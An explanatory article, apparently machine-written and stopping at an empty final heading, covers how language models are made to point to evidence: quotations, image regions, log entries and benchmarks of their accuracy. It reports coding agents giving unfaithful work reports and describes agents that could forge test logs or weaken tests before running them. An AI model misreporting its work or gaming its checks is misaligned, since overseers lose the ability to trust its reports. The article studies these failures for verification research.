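# Requiring AI models to point to their evidence: does it make their reports more honest and easier to check?

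## What it means for a model to point to its evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers by predicting text, and their false sentences are as fluent as their true ones. Readers who cannot tell them apart must either trust the answer or research the question themselves. An evidence requirement is meant to give them a middle option by making the model show where the evidence is for each claim, or single checkable statement. The part of the output that locates the evidence is called a pointer. It can be a web link, a passage number, a quotation, a rectangle on an image or a line in a log.

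Research on the idea is recent, and researchers use its terms loosely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) covers 134 papers, including 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024. Three quarters of the papers use the term "citation", meaning markers in the text that refer to a source. Many also use "attribution", a broader term for linking generated text to the material behind it, and 13% have the model quote its sources.

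An invented case shows what the requirement changes. A doctor asks a model about Belderol, a made-up drug, for a patient with moderate kidney disease. The model could answer in three ways:

- "Patients with moderate kidney disease should take no more than 20 mg of Belderol a day."
- The same sentence, followed by a link to the manufacturer's label.
- The same sentence and link, followed by words from the label: "In moderate renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg daily."

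The bare sentence gives the doctor nothing to check. The link narrows the search to one document, the drug label, which can run to dozens of pages. The quotation narrows it to one line, and a program can check whether the label contains that line before the doctor sees the answer.

### Where the evidence comes from

A model given no documents answers from its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Retrieval means finding documents and giving them to the model before it answers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that sent the user's question to Google Search and placed text from the results in the model's input. In other systems, the model answers first and the system then searches for sources that fit the answer. Among the approaches using outside evidence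 that Schreieder and colleagues counted, 58% retrieve first and 18% answer first.

Evidence can also be an image. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) explains that an encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and converts each into numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. The model can point to part of the image by writing four coordinates that define a rectangle, called a region. If the doctor had photographed the Belderol packet, the pointer would be a region around the printed dose.

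Developers can teach a model to produce pointers by scoring its answers and training it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's judgments. Menick and colleagues had raters compare pairs of answers and mark whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict the raters' preferences and then did the scoring. Scores may also come from a program that compares the output with a known result, such as the solution to a sum or a region that a person has drawn. In both cases, training increases whatever the score measures, which may not be exactly what the developers intended.

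### Why it might make reports more honest

One reason to expect an improvement is that a pointer commits the model to a specific claim, such as that the cited section of the label contains the 20 mg limit. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) turns this into a procedure for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. The agent gives a type of evidence and a locator for every claim, and a program fetches the content at that locator. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, the program compares it with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it, seeing only the claim and the cited content. In one example, the verifier rejected an agent's claim that it had emailed a report because the verifier could not retrieve the cited source.

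In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 ag
reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to establish. Few of the cases they describe involve entirely invented work. In one case, an agent submitted a fix and then reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the older version, without the fix. If the report had pointed to the health check's log line, the older version number would have appeared beside the claim.

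Commitment may also change what a model writes, but this is less certain. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite work suggesting that models describe images more accurately when they must "commit to specific spatial locations". They also cite a later study that found no causal link between training on such tasks and fewer invented objects.

The other reason is that evidence makes claims easier to check. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) were early to make this case in *WebGPT*, where they trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references. They argued that an arbitrary claim is hard to judge because it may be technical, subjective or vague. It is much easier to judge whether a given set of sources supports the claim, and to write an unambiguous procedure for doing so, which means raters agree more often. Users can therefore check answers faster, and developers get less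 noisy ratings to train on.

But the argument that evidence makes checking easier assumes that somebody checks. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. A verifier, the person or program doing the check, may accept a wrong answer because it comes with evidence. This error is called over-acceptance, and when it happens, the requirement to point to evidence has made matters worse.

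### Four questions about any pointer

When a model points to evidence for a claim, we can ask whether the evidence exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the model relied on it, and whether the source itself is true and fairly chosen. These questions are separate from whether the claim is true, since a model can give a correct dose and cite an invented reference for it. The evidence can also fall short on any one of them alone, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

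Existence can fail even when the model has read the source and reports its content correctly. Suppose the Belderol label sets a limit of 20 mg, which is medically right, but the model rewords the sentence and puts quotation marks around its own version. The doctor searches the label for those words and finds nothing. Citing a source that does not exist is a worse failure of the same kind, though Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider it relatively easy to spot.

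A quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim. Suppose a model finds, uses and exactly copies this line from a drug label: "In mild renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg daily". If the doctor's patient has moderate impairment, the line does not establish the dose. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar gap in tests of 14 models writing research reports. More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the models, while scores for whether the cited page supported the claim ranged from 24% to 77%.

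Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google gave the standard definition of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), calling it attribution to identified sources. A statement *s* is attributable to part of a source, *P*, if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Raters must first decide whether they can understand the statement on its own, given the conversation and when it took place. "It should stay below 20 mg" fails this check unless the context makes clear which drug and patients it refers to. The hearer must also agree to the whole statement, so a source that backs half of it is not enough. The definition does not require *P* to be true, so "According to the label, the limit is 20 mg" remains correct even if the label is wrong.

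Reliance concerns whether the model used the source to produce its answer. A model may have picked up the Belderol dose in training, written it down, and only then cited the label because it agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany already has "Berlin" from training. It can cite a document that names the capital, or one about Berlin's night-life merely because the word appears there. A reader can see that the night-life document doesn't support the answer, but the other citation looks the same whether or not the model used the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were post-rationalized. *OmniTrace* (2026)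 provides similar evidence from another kind of test. With documents and audio, though not with video, hiding the passages that one model had cited had less effect than hiding passages chosen by a tracing method.

A doctor who only wants the dose may not care whether the model relied on the label or answered from memory and then cited it, so long as the label supports the answer. The difference matters to someone deciding how far to trust the model next time. If the manufacturer lowers the limit from 20 mg to 10 mg, a model that relies on the label will change its answer, but one that answers from memory may well still answer 20 mg.

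Finally, the source may be outdated or selectively chosen. Menick and colleagues conceded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". The quotation may be exact, sufficient and actually used, but come from a label that the manufacturer replaced last month. Or the label may be current, but the model passed over two later safety notices that advise a lower dose. Nakano and colleagues identified an incentive for such omissions: if raters reward references that convince them, training encourages the model to choose convincing references over representative ones.

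### Claims with no single place to point to

The Belderol dose sits in one line of one document. Many of the claims people most want to check do not.

No single line can support a claim of absence such as "The Belderol label carries no warning about driving." The model has to point to the whole label, and there must be some reason to think the label would mention driving if there were a problem. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), finding nothing justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence is complete within its scope and the question falls wholly inside that scope. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

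They tested three small models on real drug labels, asking about phrases that did not appear in the text shown. A "no" was justified when the text was the full section on warnings and precautions, but the correct answer was "unknown" when it was only a single subsection. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" for 41.2% of the subsections and Gemma-4-12B for 10.5%. Qwen3.5-9B did so for 100%, but largely because it was cautious, since it accepted a justified "no" only 24.7% of the time. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning brought all three to 100% on the subsections and at least 94.8% on the full sections. That is encouraging for documents with clear boundaries, but when the models were given lists of conference papers that were incomplete and not marked as such, the same instructions left Haiku right in 27.8% of cases and Gemma in 3.4%.

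"Everything is done" is also a claim of absence, because it means that nothing remains undone. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims, and the largest group, with 110, overstated how complete the work was. In one case an agent changed a web form, passed a build and announced that all changes were made, while other controls on the same page still worked the old way. Pointers to the edits would all have been accurate, but to find what was missing, the verifier needed a list of everything the user had asked for.

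The same difficulty affects whatever a report leaves out, because a model can only attach a pointer to a claim it makes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Given a flawed note and the same note without the flaw, the models scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, had found a similar contrast in older models and suspected that a gap gives the network nothing to attend to; marking the gaps with placeholders raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fox and colleagues restored detection by splitting the search for omissions into ordinary checks, with a model first listing the facts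 in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note.

However, any such list needs to come from a source independent of the agent, because an agent that writes its own log can leave an event out of both the log and the report. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires anyone who claims that a log is complete to test it against a record the agent does not write. It treats events that no second record covers as impossible to check.

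Totals are easier to check. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. All four files existed, but the directory listing contained ten, not 14. The evidence for a total is the full list plus the arithmetic, and a program can redo the arithmetic.

A comparison needs at least two pointers and an argument that connects them. The claim "Belderol causes fewer falls than the older drug" might rest on accurate quotations from two trials, but if one trial studied patients aged 50 and the other patients aged 80, the quotations do little to support it. For a forecast, a model can cite past figures or an announced plan, but no document available today can establish what will happen. Judgements such as "Belderol is the best first choice" combine sourced facts with an unsourced weighing of them. In these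 cases, the model should break the sentence up, point to evidence for the factual parts, and mark the rest as its own inference.

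## Choosing what the model must point to: source, passage, quotation or image region

When a claim rests on one place in a document, someone has to decide how precisely the model must point to that place. Narrower pointers give the person checking the claim less to read, but models get them wrong more often.

In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off within a single model. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, to answer questions about scientific papers and identify the page, section and region that held the evidence. They scored each level with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model finds most of the right places and adds few wrong ones. The model scored 75.7 for pages, 53.2 for sections and 5.5 for regions. For regions, it also had to label how each one supported the answer.

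### What a program can check, and what it leaves to the reader

| The model gives | A program can check that | The reader still has to |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | the link opens | find the relevant part and judge whether it supports the claim |
| A passage number | the passage is one the model received | read the passage and judge it |
| A sentence number | the sentence is one the model received | judge whether the sentence is enough without its neighbours |
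| A verbatim quotation | the source contains those words | judge whether the words support the claim in context |
| A region | the coordinates fall on the page | look at the region and judge whether the evidence is there |
| A log line | the line exists, and which command produced it and when | judge whether the command tested what the claim says |

Web links are easy to produce but give the reader little information. In *Cited but Not Verified*, many of the working links led to pages that didn't support the claim. A web page can also change after the model cites it, so a system that relies on links should keep a copy of each page it cites.

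Passage and sentence numbers work when the system splits the documents up and numbers the pieces before the model sees them. The model then chooses from a fixed list, and a program can reject any number that isn't on it. This prevents the model from citing invented sources, but it can still choose the wrong passage or sentence. Sentences also lose their context when cited alone. "Do not exceed 20 mg daily" supports the doctor's claim only if the heading above it reads "Moderate renal impairment". A sensible compromise is to require the sentence and display the passage around it.

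Models that read documents as page images often fail to quote them exactly. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, asked six open models to copy their evidence word for word from PDFs. Depending on the model, only 14.9% to 40.0% of the quotations exactly matched a block of text, such as a paragraph. These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because a correct quotation that runs across two blocks counts as a failure. But even when small differences in wording were allowed, only 39.4% to 57.4% matched.

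A program can check almost nothing from an image region's coordinates alone, because any four numbers in the right range define a rectangle somewhere on the page. Researchers with an answer key can test whether a model picks the right rectangle. In ordinary use there is no key, so a person or a second model has to look at what is inside the rectangle.

### How to score a region

The standard measure is the overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the model's region *A* shares with the correct region *B* by the total area that the two cover:

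IoU(*A*, *B*) = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

Suppose the dose on the Belderol label fills a rectangle 200 units wide and 100 units tall, an area of 20,000. The model gives a rectangle of the same size, placed 50 units too far to the right. The two rectangles share an area of 150 × 100 = 15,000. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, so the overlap score is 15,000/25,000 = 0.6.

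If the model instead draws a box round the whole page, which measures 1,000 by 1,000 units, the box contains all the evidence but scores only 20,000/1,000,000 = 0.02. A model therefore can't score well by marking everything.

The overlap score can be the same for mistakes that matter very differently to a reader. A box around the top half of a table scores 0.5, and so does a box around the whole table plus an equal area of blank paper. The first box may leave out the row the reader needs, while the extra blank paper in the second does no harm. A shift of a given distance also lowers the score more when it is along the region's shorter side. If the model had placed the dose box 50 units too low instead of 50 units too far right, the score would have dropped to 0.33. Single lines of text are so thin that a small vertical shift can reduce the score to zero.

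Most tests count a region as correct if it scores 0.5 or above, but the choice of threshold can change which model looks better. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) gave models pictures with faulty captions and asked them to explain the error and mark the part of the picture it concerned. GPT-5 was right in 34.1% of cases at a threshold of 0.3, 17.4% at 0.5 and 6.5% at 0.7. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B was right less often than GPT-5 at 0.3 (30.8%), but more often at 0.5 (22.8%) and 0.7 (16.4%).

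People don't agree perfectly on regions either. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier document collection in which human annotators drew the boxes freely. The annotators' boxes had an overlap score of only 0.50 with each other because the annotators differed over how much to include.

### CiteVQA: right answers with the wrong evidence

Ma and colleagues avoided this disagreement by having a program divide every page into elements, each a whole paragraph, table, figure or note. Their benchmark, CiteVQA, asks 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese. The documents average 40.6 pages, and about half the questions involve more than one document. A model must answer the question and give the region of each element that supports its answer.

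Models also built the answer key. One searched the documents for elements that could together support a question, and questions and answers were then generated from these elements using templates based on real questions. Another model had to reach the right answer from those elements alone. Ma and colleagues discarded any question that a strong model could answer without the document.

The researchers hid the elements of the evidence one at a time to find out which mattered most. If a model that had answered correctly now failed, they labelled the hidden element crucial. Suppose the evidence for the Belderol dose consists of a dosing table and an introductory paragraph. If the model can still give the dose when the paragraph is hidden but not when the table is, only the table is crucial.

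This method misses evidence that a document repeats. If a fact appears twice, the model can read one copy while the other is hidden, so neither copy counts as crucial. Ma and colleagues dropped questions for which no single element was crucial, so CiteVQA favours facts that appear in only one place, although real reports often repeat their main figures in a summary. The key otherwise seems good, since human experts who examined 200 sampled questions rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

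The main measure is a strict score that requires both the answer and the evidence to be right. A judge model marks the answer from 0 to 5 (*Ans*) and separately marks how well the cited regions support it (*Rel*). A program calculates the share of crucial elements that the model's regions match with an overlap of at least 0.5 (*Rec*). The model gets credit for a question if

*Ans* ≥ 4 and (*Rel* ≥ 4 or *Rec* ≥ 0.6).

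A badly drawn rectangle can still pass if the judge sees good evidence inside it, and so can a region that supports the answer but isn't in the key.

| Model | Answer score | Strict score | Crucial elements found (%) | Crucial pages found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 49.9 |
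| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 57.8 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus are within 1.2 points of each other on answers and 58.5 points apart on the strict score. Someone choosing between them on answers alone would have no idea that one usually points to the right place and another usually doesn't. (The two scores are not quite on the same scale. The answer score is an average mark, while the strict score is the percentage of questions that pass, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact share of right answers with bad evidence.)

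One test question asked for the hourly rates in a contract's optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave the correct rates, starting at $170 for a technical lead, but the region it pointed to showed a different pricing table, where the corresponding figure was $145. A reader who checked the answer against that region would have concluded that the correct answer was wrong.

Part of the gap between models may come from the images they received. Gemini read the PDFs through Google's interface, while most of the open models got page images that Ma and colleagues had shrunk to fit. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but its strict score fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Anyone who requires a model to point to image regions should therefore supply the sharpest pages it can take, even if its answers seem fine without them.

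### Does the model fail to find the page?

A model might cite the wrong region because it didn't find the relevant page in a long document. Ma and colleagues tested how much searching matters by giving four open Qwen models only the pages that held the evidence. The models' answer scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. When a question came with several documents and only one was relevant, supplying just that document raised the scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points. Searching is clearly part of the difficulty, but Ma and colleagues reported only answer scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the models also marked better regions.

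Newer models lose less accuracy when they have to find the relevant pages themselves. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions people had written about real PDFs, some hundreds of pages long. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% when given only the relevant pages and 79.1% when given the whole document. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2% and 75.4%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.0% to 56.0%.

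The newest models still missed almost a fifth of the answers even when given the right page, which suggests they have trouble reading it. Adding a typed copy of the tables to the same pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points. Sourati and colleagues scored answers, not regions, so their results don't show whether these models would do better than GPT-5.4 on CiteVQA's strict score.

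Irrelevant pages affect a model's pointers as well as its answers. *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added 2 to 32 irrelevant pages to some CiteVQA questions. As the number of irrelevant pages grew, a small Qwen model cited more of them and answered fewer questions correctly.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this by dividing the work among several models. A lead model breaks the question into parts, other models each examine a single page and return any useful regions, and the lead model combines the results. On a set of questions about slides, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's answer accuracy from 57.1% to 68.4%, and a combined score for pages and regions from 6.5 to 45.9. Part of the improvement came from training the models for their roles. Across all their tests, that training raised the overlap score by an average of 23 points over the same arrangement without it.

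### Finding the evidence or writing the numbers?

If a model draws its box around the wrong part of an image, it may have picked the wrong evidence, or it may have picked the right evidence but written the wrong coordinates.

Ma and colleagues favoured the first explanation. They sorted the questions that failed the strict score and found that only 1% to 5% had a box roughly on a crucial element but badly fitted to it. Between 35% and 52% had a correct answer but the wrong page or element, and in most of the rest the answer itself was wrong. However, a model that is bad at writing coordinates will also put boxes in entirely the wrong place, and this sorting doesn't separate those errors from choosing the wrong element.

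Liu and colleagues separated the explanations by changing only the way the models expressed their evidence. They took 719 CiteVQA questions, each about a single document, and put them to six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. In one condition, the models wrote coordinates as usual. In the other, they quoted the evidence in words and a program worked out the region:

1. A parser divided every page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables.
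2. An embedding model converted each quotation, and a picture of each block, into a list of numbers, so that similar content got similar numbers.
3. A program matched each quotation to a block so that the total similarity was as high as possible, and returned the block's region.

When the models gave coordinates for their evidence, none found more than 8.1% of the crucial elements, but they found between 25.9% and 46.9% when they gave quotations instead. The share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence also fell, from 82–97% to 39–65%, and answer scores barely changed for five of the six models.

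It is tempting to conclude that the models knew where the evidence was all along and just couldn't write the numbers. The control experiments make the picture more complicated. These are the percentages of crucial elements found for three of the models:

| How the program got the region | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's coordinates | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Coordinates, moved to the best-matching block on the page | 9.8 | 22.9 | 6.5 |
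| A search using only the question | 27.1 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| A search using the question and the model's answer | 38.4 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| The model's quotations | 39.9 | 44.5 | 29.9 |

Tidying up the boxes helped only a little, so imprecise edges weren't the main problem. But searching with only the question worked much better than using the coordinates, so much of the improvement came from the search tool. Adding the model's answer to the search worked about as well as using its quotations, and better for three of the six models.

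Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' ordinary language contains information about where the evidence is. I would caution against skipping the quotations.

A search tool can find a passage that fits an answer whether or not the model used that passage, which is a form of post-rationalization. Requiring the model to quote its evidence at least commits it to particular words.

The coordinate format therefore explains much of the failure in these open models, but not all of it. Even with quotations, the best of them missed more than half of the crucial elements. When Liu and colleagues examined the misses of Qwen3-VL-8B, the most common reason was that the model had never quoted the evidence. Some models can also use coordinates effectively. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview found 68.9% of the crucial elements in CiteVQA's single-document questions by writing coordinates.

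### DocAttriBench: one page and one region

Each of the 295,554 questions in *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) concerns a single page image, so the model doesn't have to search through a long document. The researchers held back 10,535 of the questions for testing.

Like Ma and colleagues, they built the answer key by hiding elements, but they measured probability instead of waiting for the model to fail. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or word fragment, of a given answer. De Grandis and colleagues averaged the logarithms of those probabilities, first with the full page and then with one element *Q* covered:

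score(*Q*) = average log-probability with the full page − average log-probability with *Q* covered

If covering the dosing table cuts the typical probability of a token in the answer from 0.5 to 0.2, the table's score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The element with the highest score becomes the evidence. Questions were discarded if the highest score was below 0.1, a drop in probability of about 10%, or if the second-highest score was too close to it.

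To check the key, three people marked the evidence in 100 examples from each source collection. After the filtering, the automatic choices matched theirs more than 95% of the time on some collections. The selected elements also mattered to the answers of InternVL2.5, a model from a different family. Covering the selected element lowered that model's average log-probability for the answer by 0.71, compared with 0.18 for covering a random element.

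Qwen3-VL-32B did best among the general-purpose models. Its answer accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 73.2% across the seven test collections, but it got both the answer and the region right only 25.4% of the time on average. When De Grandis and colleagues gave it the correct answer and asked only for the region, its average F1 score was still 46.8. It had only one page to look at, so its errors came from trouble locating things on a page rather than searching a document.

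De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their data. On average, it then got both parts right 37.0% of the time, up from 9.4%, but its answers became less accurate on four of the seven collections.

### Combining words and regions

For text, these results suggest asking the model for a quotation and letting a program draw the region. The program should first check that the quoted words are in the document. The matching method that Liu and colleagues used always returns some block, so even an invented quotation gets a real, plausible-looking region. Rejecting weak matches only reduces the problem. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 20% of Qwen3.5-27B's citations with the highest similarity, the share that hit crucial evidence rose from 30.6% to 43.6%.

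Quotations work badly for figures, which may contain no words to copy. When it used quotations, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered 38.1% of the crucial text elements but only 9.9% of the figures. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, numbering the blocks on each page and having the model give a block's number instead. The model would then not have to produce coordinates or copy text, and a program could reject any number that matches no block.

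Even a perfectly chosen image region shows the reader only where to look. In the data Wei and colleagues assembled, 76.9% of the evidence regions stated the relevant information directly, but 20.3% required a comparison, a calculation or other reasoning. The researchers had the model label each region as quotation, compression or inference so that readers know whether to look for a matching statement or check a chain of reasoning.

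For charts, it also makes sense to require the model to state the values it read. *CrossPanel* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific figures and had them briefly explain their choices. Depending on the model, 8.42% to 56.64% of correct answers came with an explanation containing an explicit factual error. If a model writes "12% in the treated group" beside the region it points to, a reader can compare the number with the bar and catch a misreading that the region alone would not reveal.

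### Pointing to logs in an agent's report

When an agent reports on its own work, the evidence is usually in a log of the commands it ran and what they printed. OpenAI designed Codex, the coding agent it launched in May 2025, to cite terminal logs and test outputs so that users could trace what it had done.

Suppose an agent reports "All 48 tests pass" and points to entry 212 in the log. If the entry holds the command, its output, the time and the exit code (a number that is normally zero when a command succeeds), a program can confirm that the command was the test command, that the output lists 48 passes and no failures, and that nobody changed the code afterwards. The reader still has to judge whether the 48 tests cover the feature the user asked for.

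This check is reliable only if the agent can't edit the log. Coding agents can usually edit the files in their workspace, so if the log is stored there, an agent can add "48 passed" without running anything. The pointer would pass because the program would be comparing the agent's claim with the agent's own text. This can happen without intent to deceive. An agent might write "tests pass" in a progress file early on, change the code, and later cite the file as though it were a test result.

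The software that runs the agent's commands should therefore write the log itself, number the entries and store them where the agent can read but not change them. AttriSwarm has a partly similar design, in which a program outside the models keeps a ledger of the pages and regions they return. But that ledger stores the models' own judgements, including any mistakes. A test log is stronger evidence because its output comes from the test program.

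A protected log can still contain misleading entries. An agent can run a command that only prints "48 passed", and the log will accurately record the output, so the pointer should lead to the command as well as the output. An agent can also weaken the tests before running them. Entry 212 then looks fine, and the evidence of the problem is in an earlier entry that the report doesn't cite. If the result matters, the verifier should rerun the original tests on a clean copy of the finished code.

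## Getting the model to produce evidence with its answer

Once developers know what evidence a model should point to, they can ask for it in the prompt. If that proves unreliable, they can block quotations that aren't in the source, repair faulty citations afterwards, or train the model to cite its evidence.

### Asking in the prompt

The prompt should specify a format for the pointers so that a program can find each one and match it to its claim. For the Belderol question, it might read: "After every claim, give the document's number and copy the exact words that support the claim."

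Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, instructions of this kind along with questions and source documents. The models often complied only in part. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they named the right document but gave no quotation about 13% of the time. They cited least on yes-or-no questions, which they tended to answer straight away without evidence. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, but 81.8% of the citations went to the first two.

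Models also make copying mistakes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings of characters. On average, only 51.9% of the outputs matched exactly. In some, the model replaced a word or character with a plausible alternative, while in others it stopped too early or continued past the end. Even the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56.0% on the contracts, although for that task it also had to pick out the right clauses and put them in a set format.

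### Restricting quotations to the source

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. In constrained decoding, a program removes the tokens that would break a rule, and the system picks from the rest. For quotations, the rule is that the quoted words so far must appear in the source. Constrained decoding requires control over how the model generates text, so it is mainly an option for developers who run the model themselves.

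The rule guarantees that the quotation exists, but not that it is the right one. Suppose the Belderol label has separate lines for mild and moderate renal impairment. After "In", the program allows both "mild" and "moderate". If the model wrongly picks "mild", the program then only lets it continue quoting the wrong line.

This may be why simple constraints did so little for Zhang and colleagues. A rule that allowed only text consistent with the source left the average at 51.6%, because it didn't specify where the requested passage should start and stop. The score fell to zero on contracts, where the clauses had to go inside JSON. This data format writes line breaks and quotation marks as special codes, so a strict match with the source may have been impossible.

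Zhang and colleagues did better with CopyGen, a small add-on that learns when to correct the model. It compares the score of the next source token with that of the strongest alternative. The gap is usually wide when the model copies correctly and narrow when it makes an error, so CopyGen adjusts the scores when the gap is narrow. This raised exact matches to 70.3%. Training the models on the copying tasks raised them further, to 91.3%, or 95.2% with CopyGen added.

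Developers can restrict the names of sources in the same way. A model given no documents often invents references. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained small models to cite documents from their own training data by title, and allowed only titles from a known list. Training data that restated each fact in several ways and linked it to its source raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points, compared with only adding the title to the end of each document.

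### Repairing citations afterwards

A program can also correct copying errors after the model makes them. Yeginbergen and colleagues let the models write freely, then compared each quotation with the document it named. If the words didn't match exactly, the program replaced the quotation with the most similar passage, as long as their word overlap was at least 0.7. Word overlap is the number of words the two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both, similar to the overlap score for regions.

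They compared repair with prompting alone and with constrained decoding. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the quotations matched an answer key. ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, and ExpertQA covers 32 specialist fields.

| Questions and model | Prompt only | Constrained | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
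| BioASQ, Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ, Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Repair matched or beat constrained decoding in every case and beat prompting in five of the six. Menick and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 with Gopher, DeepMind's language model, before training it to cite. When they constrained its quotations, raters judged 20.7% of its answers both plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1% when a program instead chose the sentences most similar to the answer, though that version also had eight attempts to choose from.

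However, a repaired quotation can stop supporting its claim. Suppose the model writes "In moderate renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg daily", but the label has this sentence only with "mild" in place of "moderate". The two versions share nine of their eleven distinct words, an overlap of 0.82, so the program swaps in the real line. The quotation is now genuine but no longer covers the doctor's patient. Any repair should therefore come before the check for support.

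Strict formats also produce refusals. When an answer broke the format rules, Yeginbergen and colleagues let the model retry up to three times. If the retries failed, they returned a message that the model could not answer from the documents. On ASQA, the retries failed around 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the documents contained no explicit evidence to quote. But a reader who gets this message can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the model failed to format it.

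### GopherCite: training on human ratings

GopherCite combined a fixed format, constrained quotation and training. The model, a version of Gopher with 280 billion parameters, wrote a claim, then the title of a document, then a quotation, with fixed markers around each part. Inside a quotation, a program allowed only text from the supplied documents, but the model could end one fragment and begin another. Some examples in the early prompts joined fragments with an ellipsis. Every word of such a quotation comes from the documents, but the cut may have removed an important condition.

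The training went through a cycle:

1. Menick and colleagues showed Gopher a few examples of the format and had it generate tens of thousands of answers. Raters picked out the good ones, which yielded about 5,000 training examples.
2. They trained Gopher to imitate these examples. After this short training, about 75% of its quotations on new questions were exact even without the constraint.
3. They trained the reward model, which was smaller than GopherCite, on 33,242 pairs of answers. Some of the pairs were artificial, with the same answer beside a real quotation and beside random sentences, to teach the reward model to check the evidence.
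4. They trained GopherCite to score highly with the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning. A penalty applied if the quotation was missing, too short or not in the source, or if the title was wrong.
5. Raters judged the new model's answers, and the cycle began again.

Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document, so that it would judge the same material as a user. As a result, its score was the same even if the next sentence of the document or another search result contradicted the quotation.

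Raters counted an answer as good if it was plausible and its quotation supported it. On 115 short factual questions, a single answer from the imitation-trained model was good 50.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60.9%. The best model result, 80.0%, came from generating 64 answers with the imitation-trained model and showing the one the reward model scored highest. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5%. On 121 questions that called for longer explanations, the best version, which used reinforcement learning and selected from 16 answers, reached 66.9%. The reward model was therefore at least as useful for selecting answers as for training.

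### Declining to answer

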